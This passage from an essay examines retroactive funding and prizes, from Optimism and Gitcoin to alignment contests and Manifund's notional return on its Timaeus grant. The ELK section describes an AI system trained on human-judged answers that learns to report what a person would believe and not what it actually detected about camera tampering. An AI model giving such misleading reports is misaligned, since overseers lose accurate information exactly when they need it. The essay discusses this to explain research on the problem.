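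The board cut its proposal first to 20 million OP for one season and then to 5 million, 69% less than the budget for Season 7. Tools would get 3.65 million and applications 1.35 million. A later review, *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings*, attributed the cuts to the programme's "unclear ROI" (return on investment). Optimism had judged most of its spending that season by how much it increased deposits, which is a poor measure of work such as maintaining a compiler. The review conceded that retroactive funding could have achieved something even though its effects were hard to reduce to one number.

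Season 8 did begin. *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025), a bulletin covering late August and most of September, reports payments to 182 builders. *S8 Retro Funding Missions* (2025) had scheduled monthly payments for tools until January, but it's unclear how long payments continued. In *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), Optimism states that no new rounds began in the year from May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the bulletin. The update's total for retroactive funding, 81.4 million OP, is exactly 5 million more than the total in June 2025. The difference matches the Season 8 budget, although Optimism attributes the final payments to Season 7.

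Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced on 8 January 2026 that retroactive funding would stop for at least 12 months. Optimism wanted to concentrate on business customers and its own software, which it described as the core public good it provides. *Guide to Season 9* (2026) adds that letting the community allocate money no longer fitted Optimism's strategy. A participant in the later discussion *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* (2026) blamed disappointing returns instead. Both explanations may be right, since a programme with clearer benefits would have been harder to drop when the strategy changed.

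In August 2026 the programme was still paused, and Optimism expected to release no OP for it before May 2027. About 90% of the 859 million OP it had originally reserved was unspent. In its budget update, Optimism describes this money as preserved for future retroactive rewards, but in its January announcement it had said that it might propose using some or all of it for something else.

The pause weakens the incentive more than the small effects found in the evaluations do. Optimism had set aside a fifth of its tokens for retroactive funding, but a programmer who began a three-year project in early 2024 hoping for an award will probably find no round open when they finish. Even before the pause, *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* warned that builders couldn't rely on the rewards if the rules kept changing.

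The risk that a retro funder stops paying hurts slow work most. If that risk is 20% each year, the funder has an 80% chance of still paying after a one-year project, 51% after a three-year project, and 11% after a ten-year project. An investor would have to multiply the probability that the work is recognized by these figures. The contrarian project in the earlier example, already a slightly bad investment after a three-year wait, would lose almost half of its remaining value.

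### Effort and reward in two other programmes

Filecoin's retroactive awards bore little relation to the effort behind them. An analysis of 60 projects measured effort in developer months, counting one for each month in which a person made at least three contributions to the code. One project received 5,000 FIL, Filecoin's token, for 72 developer months, while another received 4,000 FIL for 36, or 60% more per developer month.

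This isn't necessarily a fault, because retroactive funding is supposed to pay for results, and a small team sometimes produces a better result than a large one. But the awards varied fairly little between projects that took enormously different amounts of effort. Unless large projects were barely more useful than small ones, a team that wanted Filecoin's money would have done best to keep its project small.

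Gitcoin took a different approach in the twenty-third round of its grants programme, dividing $600,000 among 30 established projects that it had selected in advance with Open Source Observer. According to Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Mature Builders Retro Funding Results*, each project received $10,000, and the remaining $300,000 was divided according to how far each project's score exceeded the lowest score in the group. The largest award was $39,895.

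Gitcoin chose the participants in advance, so a new project couldn't get into this round by achieving something remarkable. The selection used projects' performance in past grant rounds, and money raised in earlier rounds was also one of the metrics voters could use to set the awards. The 27 expert voters gave past fundraising more weight than the other 34 did. Some voters gave it less because it could be gamed, or because successful fundraisers already had money. The round was probably a good way to thank and support projects that had lasted, but its main lesson for an ambitious outsider was to become established first. Gitcoin never meant it to encourage newcomers, for whom it ran separate rounds.

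### What carries over to research

Software is unusually easy to evaluate. When an application uses a library, its code usually names that library, so anyone can count the library's users within months. Some alignment research can be evaluated in a similar way. If three laboratories adopted the hypothetical test for withheld answers, a retro funder could find out by asking them. But if the researcher instead argued in a paper that such tests will fail on future systems, the funder would have no adoption to count. Other researchers might cite her paper, but early citations mostly show whether the field finds an idea interesting. The paper might turn out to be right about systems that nobody builds for another ten years.

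Optimism could measure use almost continuously but couldn't tell whether its awards had caused any of it. A funder of alignment research would have the same problem and far worse information about results. The Season 7 evaluators suggested randomly choosing half of the projects that barely qualified, paying only those, and following both halves. Research funders could do the same, but it would mainly show what people do after receiving money.

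To test the incentive, a funder would have to randomize the promise instead. It could list 40 neglected research questions, choose 20 at random, and announce that it will pay for good answers to those. Several years later, judges who didn't know which questions had been chosen could compare the work on all 40. Alignment has few researchers, so some might move from the other 20 questions to the chosen ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The funder would also have to write the list, which would leave out ideas it thought pointless or had never considered.

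The part-time maintainers are the most encouraging precedent for an unpopular researcher. They already wanted to do the work, and a modest, regular payment gave them a reason to prioritize it. A researcher with a neglected idea and a day job might respond the same way. But the maintainers had a working tool and a record of who used it before they were first paid. The researcher would have to produce the equivalent in her spare time, then find a judge who could recognize it.

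## Prizes and early grants in alignment research

On several occasions, funders of alignment research have paid for work after seeing it, or judged early grants by what happened later. Most of these schemes were simple contests, and the sums were much smaller than Optimism's. But the judges specialised in alignment, so their choices are more direct evidence of whether insiders will pay for ideas they doubt.

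### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, two years after the Impact Purchase, Christiano, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev opened a prize for ideas about alignment. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, but authors had to publish them while the round was open. The judges planned to give away $5,000 but received over 40 entries and tripled the amount (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, 2018). Three more rounds followed in 2018.

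| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (November–December 2017) | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| 2 (to March 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (April–June 2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (July–December 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The round 2 figures come from *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, which also hosted the announcements. The summary gives the prize's total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

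Entries fell by about three quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. One reader pointed out that if people had been entering mainly for the money, the smaller field should have drawn some of them back. But entrants couldn't see how many rivals they had, and in round 4 each could submit only one entry. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) had suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they kept round 4 open for five and a half months, but it got the fewest entries of any round.

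They then ended the prize. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), Slepnev wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries.

The prize changed what a few people wrote. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), won round 1 with an essay on how a measure can fail once people start optimizing for it. He had drafted a fifth of it months earlier and said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, another MIRI researcher, won round 3 with an essay explaining her research agenda, which applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. She disliked publishing anything without a substantial theorem, and thought she would probably have written the essay much later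 or not at all without the prize.

Both researchers already worked on alignment, so the prize mainly got them to explain their ideas. Paying for an explanation costs much less than paying for the research. It could also help unpopular work, because a good explanation makes a result easier for outsiders to recognize. The judges liked Kosoy's essay partly because it was more accessible than earlier writing on the subject.

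Several readers still complained that most winners would have done the work anyway. One of them reviewed the awards and concluded that every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. Alexander Turner, who won prizes in rounds 3 and 4, replied that he had developed his first winning idea in 5 to 10 hours a week, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. But he had also developed it for an application to an alignment research group, so the prize wasn't his only motive. Another reader suggested paying for good work whenever it appeared and deducting any salary or grant the author had already received for it. That would have given more of the money to people like Turner and less to those MIRI was already paying.

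The one clear case of the judges rewarding somebody they disagreed with came in round 1, when they gave $2,000 to John Maxwell, who had no affiliation. They said they weren't fans of his overall proposal but found the philosophical ideas that came with it intriguing.

Garrabrant's entry for round 2 is a small piece of evidence about how visible important work is to readers. He had four posts to choose from, and readers' votes put them in the opposite order from his own ranking by importance. He wondered whether important insights are harder to follow, but also whether he overrated his newest ideas. The judges accepted all four posts as his entry.

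The prize ended too soon to test whether it could encourage slow work. One reader argued that people will spend six months developing an idea only if they are sure a prize will still exist at the end. Another hadn't finished an entry in time for round 4 and had been planning to submit it to the next round.

### Prizes for eliciting latent knowledge

The next large contest concerned a problem very close to the hypothetical test for withheld answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wanted a way to train an AI system to answer simple questions honestly whenever it knows the answer. ARC called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

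Suppose a system predicts what a security camera will show, and someone tampers with the camera so that the footage looks normal. The system may have detected the tampering, but a person watching the footage can't tell. If people train the system by rewarding answers that look right to them, it can learn to report what a person would believe instead of what it detected. These answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when people most need to know what the system detected.

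The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a situation where it would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. A promising approach that ARC hadn't considered, or one that ARC needed a new idea to defeat, could earn $50,000. Entrants could submit a rough outline to ask whether it was likely to qualify.

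These rules deal well with doubts about whether an idea will work. ARC knew of no method that survived every counterexample, and it didn't require entrants to find one. It would pay for a proposal it could later defeat, provided defeating it took something new. Entrants also knew fairly precisely what the judges would accept, which should have raised the recognition probability.

The rules gave less encouragement to researchers who disagreed with ARC about where to look for a solution. ARC suspected that better training data alone couldn't solve the problem and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure, so it held proposals that relied only on behaviour to a higher standard. Entrants could argue that some of the conditions in ARC's counterexamples were impossible or inconsistent, but a researcher who thought designing for the worst case was a waste of time had little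 to submit.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It reports awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals received an award, but none won the $50,000 prize.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have given Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $15,000 for a promising entry if he hadn't been on ARC's board. Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment. The prize would have paid him at least $500 an hour for understanding the problem well. ARC partly intended this, because it wanted people to learn enough about ELK to start contributing.

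ARC also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest. These payments were retroactive funding in the strict sense, though nobody could have expected them.

### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest set out to find arguments that could change the funder's mind. When Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched it in March 2023, they asked for essays on two questions:

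- How likely is it that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work as well and as cheaply as people, by 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe?

Open Philanthropy asked the judges of its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest to reward essays that changed or clarified their beliefs. The judges chose six winners from 135 entries and gave them $225,000 (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023).

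| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities suddenly to outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals is under 1% likely by default |
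| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the risk of catastrophe from comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk |

In a reply under the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schukraft accepted that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. He didn't find this surprising, because Open Philanthropy had asked for the best challenges to its views. He also said the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much. Some had won because they argued clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected.

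These judges paid for dissent without agreeing with it. Essays are especially suited to this, because a clear argument against your position is useful even if you keep the position. It's less clear that the same judges would pay several hundred thousand dollars for three years of experiments on a question they still considered unimportant. The winners' scepticism was also unusual mainly among people who worked on AI risk, and many economists and machine learning researchers would have found it ordinary.

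Readers wanted to know which arguments had impressed the judges. One had already published a rebuttal of the essay on markets and couldn't tell what the judges had seen in it. Another was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be taking AI risk less seriously just as it was becoming urgent. Funders who reward dissent may therefore have to defend themselves to people who mistake an award for an endorsement, which gives funders a reason to prefer less controversial winners.

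The judges all worked for Open Philanthropy. A critic asked for a broader panel, arguing that a group with strong and unusual views about AI would struggle to recognize a good case against those views. One organizer answered that the aim was to improve the funder's own thinking, which outsiders couldn't judge as well. He conceded that his colleagues might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in a style they weren't used to.

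Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters had estimated the risk of human extinction. The tournament had ended in October 2022, five months before the contest opened, and Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it specifically. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. This is the clearest example of a major AI safety funder paying afterwards for evidence against its own position. But Open Philanthropy already supported the institute, having recommended $6.3 million for its future research in December 2022.

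### What fits into a contest entry

All three contests favoured work that someone could finish and explain quickly. The first rounds of the AI Alignment Prize gave entrants two or three months to publish something. The ELK contest ran from January to the middle of February. Open Philanthropy discouraged essays longer than 5,000 words. A fourth contest, AI Alignment Awards, attracted 118 submissions on two problems its organisers had chosen: AI systems that learn the wrong goal from their training, and systems that resist correction. The organisers asked for proposals of up to 500 words, and the seven main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000.

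Long research programmes could still win if someone else had paid for them. Kosoy's agenda drew on years of work, as did *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Abram Demski and Garrabrant that shared first prize in round 4 of the AI Alignment Prize. Each received $7,500, which would cover less than a month for the example researcher whose year costs $100,000.

Short entries are also easier to judge. Reading 135 essays is a large job, but checking 135 multi-year technical projects would take a team of specialists. According to LessWrong's summary, the two main obstacles to continuing the AI Alignment Prize were the demands on the organisers' time and the prize's lack of prestige. A contest can pay an unknown person for a surprising argument, but someone planning a three-year experiment needs a backer willing to fund them from the start.

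### Rewarding early funders with influence

Early backers of a successful project could receive a larger say in where other people's money goes, instead of a profit. This may motivate backers who mainly want to do good just as well, and it avoids the legal trouble of selling shares in a charity.

*The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (Drescher, 2023) described AI Safety Impact Markets, which later became GiveWiki. Drescher's team had earlier planned an impact market, but this site instead recorded donors' gifts and used them to recommend projects. If a project did well, its supporters' track records improved, and their choices counted for more in the recommendations. Donors with no time for research could follow these recommendations. In September 2023, people who had registered an interest in following them reported combined annual donation budgets of $390,000, though they hadn't committed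 to giving any of it.

Drescher wanted to help projects that large funders never review because they are too small to justify the effort. These projects are neglected rather than disapproved of. Drescher also thought that evaluators should value outcomes that everyone considers good more highly than outcomes that people disagree about. This would give projects a reason to avoid acting against anyone's values, but it would also reduce the reward for backing research that most of the field considers misguided.

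The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, applies a similar incentive to real budgets. Volunteers can make quick Speculation Grants to applicants before the fund's regular evaluators decide. Each volunteer's budget then grows or shrinks depending on how later evaluators value those grants. Volunteers don't profit, but they still have to guess what the evaluators will think.

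In the earlier example, the contrarian project had a 6% chance of succeeding and winning recognition, and the conventional one had a 57% chance. If every approved grant of a given size earned the same budget increase, a volunteer who backed conventional projects would gain influence between nine and ten times as fast as one who backed contrarian projects. People who like unusual ideas would slowly lose influence. To prevent this, the fund would have to give much larger increases for successes that had looked unlikely, as the ACX pricing rule does.

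Manifund has increased regrantors' budgets too, though without a formula. According to its review of 2023, it gave more money that year to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, because he had made nine grants while other well-known regrantors were too busy to make many. This rewarded him for effort before anyone could know how the grants would turn out. In its appeal for the 2026 programme, Manifund (2026) proposed starting budgets of $200,000 for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 for 20 others, if it could raise $5 million. It also planned to add money during the year for people making exciting grants, presumably as judged by its staff.

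### A notional 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) tried to estimate what one of its early grants would have earned in an impact market. In August 2023 four regrantors, led by Hubinger, gave about $143,000 to a project that was planned to last six months and became Timaeus, a research organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Timaeus raised $599,700 in total that year. In 2025 it received two grants worth $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organisation called Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

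About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, a share it considered conservative. Dividing that $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on its entire regranting programme.

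This conclusion depends on how much of the grant Timaeus deserves credit for:

| Share credited to Timaeus | Notional return | Notional value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 13.6% | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million |

Below about 13.6%, the grant does not repay the whole programme. Manifund's 20% is a reasonable guess, but so is 10% if Coefficient Giving was attracted mainly by the people from the AI Security Institute.

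Manifund also assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year, but it didn't allow for dilution, which shrinks early shareholders' stakes when a start-up issues new shares to later investors. If Timaeus had issued new shares amounting to 20% of the company each year, the regrantors would have bought 4.8% of it in 2023. The next three years' shares would have cut this to 2.4%, and their stake would have been worth $3.9 million, even with 20% of the grant credited to Timaeus. The stake would have repaid the programme only if Timaeus had sold less than about 12% a year. There would be no dilution if the founders sold their own shares, as people selling impact certificates usually do.

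A more basic difficulty is that Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was funding for future research, not a price for past work. The size of such a grant depends on how much money an organisation can use, as well as on the quality of its earlier work. Three theorists who solved an important problem and wanted to stay a group of three would produce a poor return by this measure. So would anyone whose results Coefficient Giving didn't like, because the calculation depends almost entirely on its approval.

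Later funding also does not measure harm. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review for Manifund, criticised a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark, partly because benchmarks can help companies make AI more capable. If Epoch's benchmark became popular and attracted large grants, Manifund's method would record a great success, whether or not the benchmark had helped companies in this way.

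Manifund chose Timaeus for this comparison because it had done so well, and says it might be the best AI safety grant anyone made in 2023. Choosing the winner is fairer than it sounds, because venture investors also expect one success to pay for many failures, and Manifund compared the winner with the cost of all its regrants, including failures. But the result is weak evidence that its regrantors can repeat this success. If 30 small grant programmes each had a 5% chance of backing such a success by luck, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them would back one.

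The regrantors may also have had less effect than the calculation implies. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, but credited Manifund with helping it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, was "pretty sure" that the early public support had played a significant role in winning later grants. Hoogland knows the history best, but grantees seldom tell a funder that its money made no difference.

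Nobody received the $7.6 million. Manifund imagines regrantors selling their stakes when Timaeus merged and spending the proceeds on new projects. A funder would have had to spend $32 million to buy out everyone who gave in 2023, and more to buy out those who gave in 2024 and 2025. That money would have paid for work already done, at a time when Resolution was raising money for new research. The spending might be worthwhile if the prospect of such payments brought in many more good early donors. The Timaeus grant can't show whether it would, because the regrantors made it without expecting to be paid.

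### How unpopular was developmental interpretability?

Most of the field did not dismiss Timaeus's idea, developmental interpretability, in 2023, which makes Timaeus a much weaker example for advocates of impact markets. Developmental interpretability studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how certain statistical models learn, to look for sudden transitions in which new structure appears. Its proponents hoped that understanding these transitions would help people detect dangerous properties as they develop.

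Richardson wrote that hardly anyone had applied singular learning theory to alignment before, and that the strongest version of the idea might well be false but would matter a lot if true. The original project aimed only to find out whether the approach was worth pursuing. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in a training programme, so he knew things about Hoogland that other funders didn't. Investors in an impact market are supposed to profit from this sort of knowledge.

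But few people seem to have rejected it. When another Manifund regrantor, Adam Gleave, paid for an introduction to singular learning theory in 2023, he described an "explosion of interest" in the subject among alignment researchers. There had already been a conference on it that year. Four regrantors supported Hoogland's project, and a much larger fund did the same within months. Supporting the project was an early bet on a fashionable idea with uncertain prospects, rather than on contrarian research.

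A smaller grant from the same year may come closer. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, had inexpensive experiments in mind but wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for the desk and model access he needed. Becker thought this was preposterous and paid him $7,200 to work for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. But Long was hesitating to ask AI companies for help, so the story doesn't show whether other funders would have turned him down.

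### Money for odd ideas in 2026

Hubinger and Becker both paid in advance, and so do the new programmes for small AI safety projects that Manifund recommended in mid-2026. One is a $1 million round for work that existing funders tend to overlook, and its first reviewers are three Manifund regrantors. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, runs another and asks for unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund. By mid-2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety.

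Gao's programme targets contrarian research more openly than any of the contests, and it does not use retroactive payment. An applicant has to convince only Gao, who has said he wants strange ideas. But his ten grants totalled $100,000, so a researcher who needs that much for one year would have to find a much larger funder with the same tastes.

More people may soon be able to give like this. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgment but little cash, which is changing as their shares become easier to sell. It is asking them to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves, and treats Gao's grants as a trial of the idea. Someone giving away his own money can back an idea that all his colleagues dislike, and doesn't need a later evaluator to restore his budget. But he may be less independent than he looks, since people at the same few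 companies tend to hear about the same projects and share many opinions about what matters in alignment.
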